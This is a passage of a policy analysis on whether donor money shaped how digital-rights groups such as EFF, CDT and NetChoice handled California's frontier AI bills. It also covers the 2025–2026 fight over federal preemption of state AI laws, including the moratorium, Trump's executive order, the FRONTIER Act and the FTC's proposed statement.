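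Courts sometimes approve *cy pres* awards, which send part of a class-action settlement to a non-profit when it is impractical to pay every victim. The parties usually propose the recipient, so a defendant might favour a group it considers friendly. But the award is a single payment, so the defendant has no later payment to withhold if the group criticises it. EFF received a $1 million *cy pres* award from Google's privacy settlement in 2011.

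Project grants probably shape a group's priorities more than any other kind of funding, because they pay for specified work. A group that accepts a grant to study open models may spend the year on that instead of police surveillance, even if none of its opinions change.

### EFF's accounts

Companies supplied a much smaller share of EFF's income in 2023–24 than they had ten years earlier, according to its *Annual Report* for 2024 and its *Statement of Activities* (2015).

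| Source of EFF's income | 2014 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, including members and bequests | $4.8 million (33%) | $19.2 million (58%) |
| Individuals giving through foundations | Not listed separately | $1.1 million (3%) |
| Foundation grants | $2.6 million (18%) | $0.8 million (2%) |
| Settlement awards (cy pres) | $1.3 million (9%) | $6.1 million (18%) |
| Company money directed by customers or employees | $3.8 million (26%) | $0.7 million (2%) |
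| Other company gifts | $0.6 million (4%) | $0.2 million (0.7%) |
| Investments, donated legal work and other income | $1.5 million (10%) | $5.1 million (15%) |
| Total | $14.6 million | $33.2 million |

Most of the company money EFF received in 2014 came through Humble Bundle, an online shop that sells video games and lets buyers send part of the price to charity. In 2017 Consumer Watchdog and its allies inferred that Google was a likely source of EFF's rapid growth between 2011 and 2015. But even if Google had paid all of EFF's other company donations ($581,392) and settlement awards ($1.3 million) in 2014, Humble Bundle would have brought in twice as much.

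Much of EFF's 2023–24 income came from windfalls. Bequests brought in $11.7 million, more than a third of all income, and carry no risk that the donor will threaten to stop giving. A single award from a lawsuit against Wells Fargo was worth $5.7 million, over six times what all companies gave. Company gifts not directed by employees or customers totaled $235,800, enough to fund about four days of EFF's work.

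EFF names four company donors in both its 2024 report and its *2025 Annual Report*: Fastly, which speeds up the delivery of websites; the search engine DuckDuckGo; Corellium, which makes tools for testing phone security; and No Starch Press, a publisher of technical books. None is known for training models near the threshold in the frontier bills. They may still have an interest in EFF's other work. For example, DuckDuckGo competes with Google, and EFF campaigns against the power of large platforms.

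The accounts contain less detail about wealthy individuals. People who gave more than $50,000, directly or through foundations, contributed $1.7 million, almost twice as much as companies did. EFF does not list these donors, so an AI executive or investor could be among them. Its reason for keeping their names private predates the dispute over AI. EFF says opponents have tried to obtain its donor records to intimidate supporters.

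EFF's budget appears tighter in more recent figures. 990finder's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc*, a summary of tax filings, lists revenue of $21.6 million and expenses of $25.8 million for a year that probably ended in June 2025. Income from bequests and lawsuits varies, so one deficit does not prove a crisis. But a deficit gives a group more reason to look for sponsors, and in July 2026 EFF was asking companies for cash, grants, free products and event sponsorship. Outsiders should be able to see if the share of its income from companies rises, because EFF's *Annual Reports and Financial Information* goes back to 2006.

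The table covers only EFF, so it cannot show whether company money mattered at FIRE, the ACLU, CDT, TechFreedom, R Street or the Abundance Institute. Each group's accounts would need the same check, and the lack of figures here is not evidence that these groups are hiding anything. Consumer Watchdog counted more than $4.75 million from Google to CDT, but its count ended in 2017, years before the first frontier bill. Chamber of Progress and NetChoice are simpler cases because both are trade associations with company backing. For them, the relevant questions are which companies pay the most and whether the association ever opposes those companies.

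### What the groups promise

EFF states in its donor policy, last updated in May 2022, that "donors do not set or influence our agenda or our positions". Under the policy, EFF steers donors towards its general funds. A donor may reserve money for a particular project but may not tell EFF how to carry it out. EFF's lawyers and activists do not have to raise their own salaries, so they have less reason to please a donor.

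The policy also covers shares, which start-up founders and early employees sometimes donate. EFF generally sells a donated asset within three business days of the first reasonable opportunity to sell it on a public exchange, so that it has no financial stake in a company's success. But shares in a private company don't trade on a public exchange, and EFF may hold them until it can sell. If an early employee of a private AI developer donated stock, EFF could own a small part of a company that a bill would regulate. EFF's published accounts show no such gift, and under the policy, staff must avoid even the appearance of taking positions for financial reasons.

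EFF goes further in a fundraising post for businesses, saying it refuses money from Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Tesla. The list includes several of the companies with the most to lose from AI regulation, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz. EFF's general policy lets it reject any gift that would undermine its values, so it could turn those three down, but the published list does not oblige it to. The post also does not explain how the ban applies to a Google engineer's matched donation or to another court settlement.

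EFF tells potential donors in the same post that "digital rights are good for business", arguing that companies benefit when it fights bad patents or protects people's right to repair what they own. A company that agrees doesn't need to change EFF's opinions, because it can pay for more of the work it already likes. EFF can accept such a gift and keep its promise of independence, but the gift may still influence which causes get the most lawyers.

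Chamber of Progress makes a similar promise at the end of its press releases, which say that its corporate partners have neither a vote on its positions nor a veto over them. This matters because it stops one company from blocking a statement that the staff want to make, but a partner could still influence the group by being able to stop paying. The promise would be more convincing with an example of the group taking a position that its largest partners opposed.

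EFF's campaigns against large companies are only partial evidence that it keeps its promise about donors. It spent almost five years pressing Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, to stop helping police request customers' footage, and in 2024 Ring agreed to shut down its request tool. This makes it hard to call EFF a general ally of big technology firms. But EFF refuses Amazon's money, so the campaign does not show how it would treat a donor.

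### What happened after companies gave

The best evidence on whether donations change advocacy comes from public comments on proposed federal rules. US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, accept comments and respond to them before finalizing it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched these comments with gifts from the charitable foundations of large American companies. The data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 non-profits that had commented between 2003 and 2016.

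They first examined whether a company and a non-profit were more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had donated to the non-profit that year or the year before. The answer depends heavily on the comparison used.

| What the comparison takes into account | Extra chance of commenting on the same rule after a gift |
|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 percentage points |
| The year, and how active each organisation usually is | 0.727 |
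| The year, and how often this particular pair usually comments together | 0.133 |
| The pair's usual behaviour, and how active each organisation was that year | 0.080 |

The first row mostly reflects shared interests. A drug company, for example, gives to medical charities, and both comment on medical rules whether or not the money has any effect. The third row removes the influence of these shared interests by comparing each pair with itself at other times, which shrinks the gap by almost nine-tenths. Only 0.175 percent of all possible pairs commented on the same rule in an average year, so the remaining increase of 0.133 percentage points is still a rise of 76 percent.

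This comparison could remove coincidence, but it could also understate influence. If a company gave to a charity every year and the charity supported the company every year, the method would treat their alliance as normal for that pair because neither changed its behaviour.

Bertrand and colleagues then measured how closely the comments' wording matched, giving more weight to words that were rare in other comments. After a gift, a non-profit's comment was closer to the donor's by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation. When the economists compared each pair of donor and non-profit only with itself, the figure was 6.1 percent. Both effects are small, and the second meets only the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance.

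Two organisations can use similar words and still disagree. Both might write about "compliance costs", for example, while one complains of them and the other calls them trivial. The economists therefore also scored how negative each comment was. They found no sign that gifts went to groups with opposing views, which makes that alternative explanation less likely. But they found no increase in agreement either, so the result does not show that the non-profits had moved towards their donors' opinions.

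Agencies seemed to pay more attention to a company when a group it had recently funded had also commented. Their published discussion of the final rule was about 16 percent of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company 33 percent more often. Controlling for the company's lobbying spending hardly changed these results. But the economists could not observe every private conversation, and a company running a serious campaign might have arranged meetings as well as donations.

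The timing of the gifts is the strongest reason to think the money had some effect. In the strictest comparison, a company's gift to a charity in the year before the comments predicted that both would comment on the same rule, but a gift in the year after did not. If shared interests alone explained the pattern, later gifts should have predicted it too.

### Paying for opinions or paying for volume

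Bertrand and colleagues offered two explanations. In the first, "comments for sale", a non-profit changes what it says in return for money. In the second, "comments facilitation", a company finds a group that already agrees with it and pays for that group to be heard. The statistics cannot fully separate the two explanations, because a company might donate just when a subject comes up on which the group already agrees with it.

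Some cases look much more like groups selling their support. The Florida branch of the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, received $225,000 from the electricity company Florida Power and Light, then sent regulators comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The regulators cited those comments when they weakened the state's energy-saving goals. In Ohio, several charities wrote in support of a rescue for a bankrupt power company, and hidden data in the files showed that the company's lobbyist had created the files. A dentists' association called soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay, but called the evidence unclear after it received $1 million from Coca-Cola's foundation.

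Donors can also punish disagreement. When the NAACP's branch in St. Louis criticised coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, Peabody Coal stopped giving it money. These cases became public through leaks, lawsuits and investigations, so they are not typical of charitable giving. They show that a changed position, a copied draft or a threat to withdraw money is good evidence of donor influence.

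Company funding can mislead a legislator even when it goes to groups that already agree with the company. Suppose ten non-profits are evenly split on a bill, and a company pays for the five on its side to send staff to the hearing. The staff give their sincere views, but the legislator hears mostly from one side and may wrongly conclude that most of the groups agree with the company, especially if nobody mentions the payments.

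### From thousands of groups to one

The findings are a reason to ask about a group's donors, but they do not show what happened in any particular group. Joint comments were rare even among pairs linked by a recent gift. Most company giving probably has nothing to do with politics. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3 percent of it may be politically motivated, which is still 2.5 times what companies' political action committees contribute each year.

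Frontier AI also differs from the cases in the data. The data cover federal rules, which agencies write after inviting comments, while state legislators vote on AI bills after committee hearings and private meetings. The economists studied companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500, two lists of large American firms. A private partnership such as Andreessen Horowitz would not qualify, and Anthropic did not yet exist. The economists also had to leave out direct company gifts and executives' personal gifts because nobody could trace them reliably.

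Bertrand and colleagues compared kinds of organisation and industry, and their results have conflicting implications for AI. They found weak evidence that policy and research groups were harder to influence than other non-profits. However, the link between gifts and comments was stronger for contentious rules and for industries that a few companies dominate. Frontier AI bills are contentious, and very few companies train models large enough to fall under them.

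Suppose an AI developer's foundation gives a digital-rights group $200,000 in January, and in June the developer and the group both object to the same safety bill. If the group had published the same objection five years earlier, the gift cannot have created its opinion, though it may have paid for the group's trip to the state capitol. If the group had supported similar bills until the December before the gift, its members would have good reason to ask why it changed its position, though the cause might be new evidence or a new director. An email showing that the developer edited the group's letter would be much stronger evidence of influence than the timing.

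### Whether EFF's position follows its donors

EFF made its main arguments before the frontier AI bills existed, in its encryption case and its campaign against SESTA. No published gift coincides with a change in EFF's position, and a large cloud company is unlikely to have paid EFF to call for a public computing cluster.

EFF and the largest platforms sometimes agree without an obvious financial reason. EFF filed a brief in the Supreme Court cases NetChoice brought over social media moderation, and in July 2024 it welcomed the ruling that platforms have a First Amendment right to choose what they publish. Google and Meta wanted that result too. That same year, EFF celebrated the return of net neutrality rules, which restrict internet providers, another set of powerful companies. A consistent view of users' rights explains these positions better than loyalty to an industry does.

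EFF also had a link to the other side of the AI dispute. According to EFF, the Georgia chapter of Encode Justice joined a network of local groups that EFF supports in 2024. Encode Justice was one of SB 1047's three sponsors. The network works on digital rights in general, so one can infer little about the bill from this link. But anyone who treats every link between EFF and a company as evidence of influence would have to count this one too.

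The remaining doubt is whether large personal gifts influenced EFF's decision not to register a position on SB 53. A donor could conceivably have encouraged EFF to work on other things, but no document suggests that one did.

### Joint letters as evidence of funding

The record shows that the policy institutes acted jointly with other groups, but it does not show payments. R Street and TechFreedom signed the August 2024 veto letter on SB 1047 alongside NetChoice and Chamber of Progress. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the signers said they came "from across the ideological spectrum".

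Coalitions have good reason to advertise their variety. Bertrand and colleagues cite Geoffrey Lorenz's research on bills in Congress from 2005 to 2014, which found that support from diverse interests improved a bill's chance of consideration in committee, but coalition size did not. However, a centre-left group and a free-market one can have the same donor. The letter to Newsom contained no information about who funded its signers, so he could not tell from it how many independent opinions he had received.

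An online petition against the bill, *Open Letter*, had 228 signatures in September 2024. Five of the signers worked for the Abundance Institute, three for Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency business, three for Meta and two for Nvidia. None listed EFF, FIRE, the ACLU or CDT as an affiliation. The signatures show that these people wanted the same result, but they don't prove that one signer's employer paid another's.

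Signatories gave different reasons for signing. Many founders warned that companies would leave California or that innovation would suffer. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, instead argued that a duty of reasonable care would make developers copy each other's safety practices, because doing what everyone else does is the safest defence in court. His argument is about safety and does not depend on protecting any company's profits. This is mild evidence that he had thought about the bill for himself, but it does not show who paid for the work.

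### Money behind the supporters of the bills

Opponents of SB 1047 accused its supporters of having financial motives too. One person who signed the petition without naming an employer wrote that supporters stood to gain money and had set up companies to benefit from the bill, but he gave no company names or amounts. An investor at Samsung Next complained about thought leaders who "make their livings by inspiring fear". That could be a fair warning about incentives, but it applies equally to investors, who profit from optimism about the companies they own.

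The public record fits poorly with a claim by the chief executive of Nous Research, an AI start-up, that the bill was an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies. If he were right, large developers would be the bootleggers in Yandle's theory, supporting a rule because it hurt their rivals. But OpenAI opposed the bill, and employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the same petition as the start-up's chief executive. Anthropic offered support only if Wiener amended the bill, and the changes it wanted made the duties lighter.

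Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has funded work on AI risk. A critic who blames its money for a bill should meet the same standard that applies to company money in EFF. For SB 1047, the critic would need to show a dated grant to one of the three sponsors and some sign that the sponsor's position or priorities changed afterwards. A grant to the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction would not be enough, because the sponsor was its affiliated Action Fund, which could have different donors.

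*Hall of Mirrors* measured gifts from company foundations, so it offers little direct evidence here, but its two explanations still apply. Facilitation is the more likely one, because a foundation worried about catastrophic AI risk will choose groups that already share that worry. The grants could still determine how many staff those groups have and whether they work on catastrophic risk or on discrimination in hiring.

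A philanthropic foundation does not sell AI models, which removes one reason to suspect its motives. It can still have a strong agenda, and its founders may own shares in companies that a bill would help or harm. Legislators should be careful about counting three supporters of a bill as separate voices if they all depend on one foundation, just as they should with three opponents who all depend on one company. The simplest remedy in both cases is for witnesses to name any donor with an interest in the bill when they testify.

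## The split over federal preemption

Company money would matter most if it kept a group quiet when a donor's interests conflicted with the group's principles. The fight over federal preemption created such a conflict in 2025, when Congress and then President Trump tried to block state AI laws. Much of the technology industry supported these efforts. EFF, the ACLU and CDT opposed them, although EFF had found serious faults in SB 1047 and both EFF and the ACLU often fight state laws in court.

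Federal law displaces state law mainly when Congress passes a statute that expressly overrides state rules, or when a court finds that a state rule conflicts with a federal one or obstructs its purpose. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that in either case, companies must obey a state law until a court rules against it.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 14 May 2025 a House committee approved a ban on enforcing state and local AI laws, according to NCLC's coalition letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The House passed the ban eight days later as part of H.R. 1, a budget bill. The ban would have stopped states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision-making for ten years. It would have covered rules on facial recognition and automated hiring, as well as New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature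 passed that June.

Supporters and opponents disagreed about which laws the ban would cover. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* described it as applying to laws that specifically target AI. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil-rights organisations, feared that it would also obstruct general laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection whenever a company used AI. The ban's phrase "otherwise regulating" is broad enough to make that fear reasonable, though a court might have read it more narrowly.

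Putting the moratorium in a budget bill created a procedural problem. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Mintz (2025), another law firm, expected the Senate's parliamentarian to rule on whether the moratorium complied. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal programme for expanding broadband.

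More than 50 organisations, including EFF, the ACLU and CDT, signed a letter that The Leadership Conference sent to senators that month. They told senators to remove the moratorium entirely, arguing that no edits could fix it. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* reported that moratorium supporters replied that the country needed one federal standard instead of a patchwork of state laws, although Congress was not close to passing one.

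On 30 June the ACLU's Venzke (2025) asked senators to vote for an amendment striking the moratorium. He warned that the ACLU would count each senator's vote in its published ratings. He objected that states would have to choose between regulating AI and expanding broadband, which was somewhat too strong. According to *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), the final drafts would have put broadband money at risk only for states that accepted part of a new $500 million fund.

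The Senate removed the moratorium the next day by 99 votes to 1. Civil-liberties groups deserve only a small part of the credit. Seventeen Republican governors had also written to the Senate opposing the moratorium, and they had far more influence over Republican senators than the ACLU did.

### The defence bill and the December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn through the yearly defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). On 19 November a much larger coalition objected in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The signers included CDT, unions, parents' groups and Encode AI, which had co-sponsored both California bills. Mozilla also signed, although it had opposed SB 1047 a year earlier.

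EFF and the ACLU did not sign this letter, but EFF sent Congress its own, which opposed preemption whether through the defence bill, a standalone bill or an executive order. EFF accused supporters of preemption of serving "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules".

Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. A draft executive order had also leaked. Bullock dates the leak to the same day as the coalition's letter, while DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) dates it to a day later. Morrison Foerster (2025) reported that the White House delayed the order amid objections from members of both parties. Trump signed a revised version on 11 December.

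Trump gave three reasons for the order, which appears in the Federal Register (2025): that fifty sets of rules burden companies, that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. He directed federal agencies to act in several ways:

- The Attorney General would set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
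- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and make the states that had them ineligible for some of their broadband money. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
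- White House advisers would draft legislation to preempt state laws, but not those on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI.

The order required the Commerce Department's list to include any law that might make developers disclose information "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". NetChoice had raised this compelled-speech objection against the RAISE Act six months earlier. The order did not name SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but Bullock presumed that the proposed FCC standard was aimed at laws like them.

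NetChoice applauded the order the day Trump signed it. In its press release, *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*, Patrick Hedger, who had written the letter on the RAISE Act, said he was "particularly encouraged" by the order's focus on the First Amendment and offered to help the administration defend free speech. The release also presented the future FCC transparency rules as a benefit. But the First Amendment binds the federal government too, so if a state cannot make a company describe its safety plans because that is compelled speech, a federal agency cannot either. NetChoice could reply that a federal rule might require only plain facts, but NetChoice did not set that condition.

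### How much the order could do

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and this order was not presented as doing so. Its effect depended on lawsuits, grants and the agencies' existing powers, all of which had weaknesses.

In September 2025 Andreessen Horowitz offered one theory for the lawsuits, arguing that some state AI laws violate the Constitution's commerce clause, which courts read as limiting how far states may burden trade with other states. The firm relied on a 1970 Supreme Court ruling that a law is unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, and claimed that bills such as the RAISE Act were unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock answered that legislatures, not judges, normally decide whether a safety law's benefits justify its burdens. He also cited a 2023 case about pork, in which the Court generally confined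 such challenges to laws that favour a state's own businesses. The frontier laws treat a developer in Texas the same as one in California, so Bullock's argument seems stronger.

The funding threat could work even if those lawsuits failed. According to Bullock, more than $21 billion in broadband money was at stake, which states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. He was unsure whether the administration could legally withhold it. Earlier that month, a federal court in Rhode Island had ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. Still, a state might drop a bill to avoid years of delay. Bullock quoted two commentators who had said during the moratorium fight that small conservative states needed broadband money, while California and New York could do without it. The threat was therefore weakest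 against those two states, both of which had frontier AI laws.

The FCC's authority was the most doubtful. The agency regulates telecommunications, and Bullock cited a strong supporter of preemption who had called using communications law against state AI rules "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

### Federal action in 2026

The administration won little in 2026 that would override state frontier AI laws. On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework, which again called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the framework "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

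After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement in May, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have helped, but Polis had long disliked the law and had supported federal preemption to get rid of it, as Bullock noted. Colorado is therefore a poor guide to how California or New York would respond to such lawsuits.

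In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI framework on 4 June that would preempt state laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

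The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set conditions on their own purchases.

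Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaced this clause with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A federal floor may be hard to apply. If a state required developers to report incidents within 24 hours but required no audits, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but required a yearly audit, a court would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or duty by duty. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, which was their main complaint.

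The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) based its case for one national standard mostly on cost. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) noted that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that companies wanted consistent rules and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

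Opposition to broad preemption remained bipartisan. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the same audience that three years was "a lifetime in AI". He planned to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. In late November the National Governors Association asked Congress to oversee national and international risks and leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That division could make the federal government responsible for frontier safety and leave discrimination and child safety to the states.

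### Speech objections to the FTC's plan

The FTC made the administration's most direct attempt to use the speech argument to preempt state laws. On 1 July, almost four months after the order's deadline, its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC would pursue AI companies that distort their systems' outputs towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones. The FTC reasoned that AI companies promise useful and accurate answers, so a company that secretly pursues some other aim deceives its customers. Federal law would then override any state law that required the deception.

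Groups that disagreed about state AI laws united against this plan. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argued that nobody can enforce a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective. They recalled that in 2004 the FTC's chairman refused to investigate whether Fox News was really "Fair and Balanced", because he would have had to judge its journalism. The FTC had inferred that users trust AI from Anthropic's finding that only 8.7 percent of them check important claims. They considered this evidence weak, since people may skip checking because they are busy. The FTC would have let a company avoid liability by disclosing its hidden priorities, but they called that compelled speech too, because whether a model gives the best possible answer is a matter of opinion.

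Their argument is strongest for political bias. It would not protect a company that advertised a specific, false test result. They also accepted that the FTC may act against claims it can easily disprove, especially health claims.

*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) reached the same conclusion and also called the proposal a prior restraint, a charge that EFF had not made against SB 1047. Because the FTC's statement would not be binding, the groups relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In that case a Rhode Island commission could not ban books but warned distributors about titles it disliked, and the Supreme Court treated the warnings as censorship. The comparison is fair if developers change their models out of fear of the FTC, but weaker if the agency acts only once it can prove that a company deceived someone.

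Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF also denied that the FTC could preempt state laws through a policy statement, which lacks the force of law. The FTC had not identified a state law that required deception. Trump's main example had been Colorado's law, which the state had already replaced.

The Cato Institute agreed with the FTC that state AI bills would violate free speech but questioned the agency's authority and the scope of its plan. The International Center for Law & Economics, which often favours light regulation, complained that the FTC had largely avoided asking when AI output is protected speech. The Future of Free Speech (2026) and Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026) called the plan unconstitutional. At the end of November, the FTC's statement was still a proposal.

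EFF's comments also help explain its view of safety disclosures. The three groups thought a state or federal law might constitutionally require developers to publish "model cards", which are standard summaries of technical facts about a model, or system prompts they have already written. They objected to making a company characterise its own values. To support requiring model cards, they cited a 2025 proposal by Matt Perault of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By their standard, a developer's test results would be easier to require than its opinion of catastrophic risk, but they did not apply the standard to SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

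### Who took which side

The groups' positions on preemption do not match their positions on frontier bills very closely.

| Organisation | Date | Position on preemption | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | June 2025 | Against; scored the Senate vote | State laws on discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots |
| EFF | June 2025 to July 2026 | Against, in any bill or order | Companies would write their own rules; agencies lack the power |
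| CDT | June and November 2025 | Against, in two joint letters | Civil rights and consumer protection |
| Mozilla | November 2025 | Against, in a joint letter | Same as CDT |
| FIRE | January 2026 | No position found | Objected to state AI bills on speech grounds |
| TechFreedom | July 2026 | No position found | Opposed the FTC's plan on speech grounds |
| Adam Thierer of R Street | 2025 | For | A patchwork would help China catch up |
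| Abundance Institute | – | No position found | – |
| NetChoice | December 2025 | For | Patchwork of laws; First Amendment |
| CCIA | November 2025 to December 2026 | For a national standard | Cost and conflicting rules |
| Andreessen Horowitz | September 2025 | Argued that some state laws are unconstitutional | Interstate commerce |
| Meta and OpenAI | – | No dated position found | – |

Thierer and Kevin Frazier wrote an article urging Congress "to get serious about preemption". The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* quotes the article and replies to it. Their view is not necessarily R Street's official one.

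The blanks for Meta and OpenAI do not mean the companies were neutral. Mintz reported general support for the moratorium from technology companies and, more surprisingly, from several privacy and advocacy groups, but named none of them. OpenAI's support for the Illinois law in 2026 does not establish its view on preemption either, since a company can accept a state law and still prefer a federal one.

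FIRE's position is the hardest to interpret. Its *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) criticised chatbot warnings, deepfake laws and broad bills that compel disclosures. Legislative counsel John Coleman took the same approach in his Kentucky testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech* (2026), which explained how existing First Amendment doctrine applies to AI laws. Elsewhere, FIRE praised states that held back from passing new AI laws. FIRE had an obvious reason to support a moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing many of the laws it disliked. But it also had a reason for caution, because a federal AI law could restrict speech in every state at once.

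### Opposing a bill without wanting Congress to block it

A group can criticise a state bill and defend the state's right to pass it without contradicting itself, because whether the bill is a good law is a separate question from which government should decide. Similarly, somebody may vote against a city's parking plan and still object if the state abolishes the city council.

The Leadership Conference and its co-signers acknowledged in their letter that many state AI bills were still under debate, "including by signatories to this letter". They defended state laws that required testing of facial recognition, and cited Black people whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match. EFF and the ACLU had fought police surveillance for years, so the moratorium would have blocked laws they valued along with others they disliked.

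EFF was fighting AB 412, California's bill on copyright records for AI training. It still opposed the 2025 moratorium, which would have stopped California from enforcing such a law.

Suppose a civil-liberties group thinks a state's chatbot law violates the First Amendment but supports the state's limits on police cameras. It can ask a court to strike down the chatbot law, and the camera limits stay in force. A federal moratorium would end both, whether or not either one violates anyone's rights. But a group that defends state power accepts that people may censor themselves for years before a judge rules.

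The same reasoning applies to the laws requiring notices on AI-made political ads, which the letter's signers also defended. FIRE pointed out that a court had struck down California's restrictions on election deepfakes, including the required disclosures. A signer could believe some of those laws are unconstitutional and still want courts, not Congress, to remove them.

EFF never opposed SB 1047 on the ground that only Congress should regulate AI, so its later letter asking Congress not to preempt "stronger" state laws was not inconsistent. The letter objected to preempting "stronger" laws, so EFF could accept a federal law that sets a minimum.

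None of this makes EFF or the ACLU a supporter of frontier safety laws. Venzke wrote about discrimination in housing, credit, education and jobs, and about data centres, deepfakes and chatbots, but not about catastrophic risk. CDT and Mozilla came a little closer, because the November letter they signed mentioned AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

The original FRONTIER Act would be a much better test of why EFF and the ACLU oppose preemption than the moratorium was, because it would displace state frontier rules but leave most state laws on discrimination and surveillance alone. If the two groups opposed it as strongly as they opposed the moratorium, they would be defending either state frontier laws or state power in general. Published accounts of the bill up to early December quote EPIC and CCIA but give no position for EFF or the ACLU.

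### Principle, money and borrowed arguments

The preemption fight supports the view that EFF had earlier sided with industry on principle. EFF agreed with companies about parts of SB 1047 but opposed them on the moratorium, which would have weakened laws it valued. A group that followed companies' wishes would have supported the moratorium or stayed quiet. This reasoning does not apply to the ACLU and CDT, which had taken no position on SB 1047 and so had not sided with industry on that bill.

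CDT's opposition to preemption is the best evidence against shared funding as an explanation for the groups' positions, because Google had given CDT millions of dollars in earlier years. EFF's opposition is weaker evidence, since companies supply so little of its income that it risked little by disagreeing with them. Mozilla's position also shows that an organisation can oppose a frontier bill to protect open models without wanting to end state regulation.

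The evidence does not show whether belief or money motivated the policy institutes that stayed closer to industry. Thierer's support for preemption fits his long-standing preference for light regulation, but it would also please an AI company that donated to R Street. Belief in limited government does not determine a position on preemption either, because many conservatives want both fewer rules and stronger states, and the 17 Republican governors sided with the states.

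TechFreedom and Cato showed some independence when they criticised the FTC's plan, since it might have helped defeat state laws. But the plan would also have let federal officials investigate AI companies over their models' answers, which those companies had reason to fear, so opposing it did not clearly go against the interests of industry donors. Stronger evidence of independence would be a free-market institute opposing a preemption bill that AI companies wanted, arguing that states should decide.

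NetChoice best fits the view that industry groups used the speech argument tactically. It had called New York's disclosure duty compelled speech, then welcomed an order that could lead to a federal disclosure duty. The other business advocates relied less on speech: CCIA emphasized cost and consistency, and Andreessen Horowitz emphasized interstate commerce. This makes an industry-wide strategy built on the speech argument less likely, but it also suggests that most of them wanted preemption mainly for other reasons.

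NetChoice may still be sincere, given its long record of First Amendment lawsuits. MLex's *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* reports that even supporters of preemption had concerns about the FTC's plan. If NetChoice objected to the plan, that would be better evidence of principle than its praise for the order, because it would be opposing one of the administration's few tools for blocking state laws.

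## Why SB 1047 was vetoed and the RAISE Act rewritten

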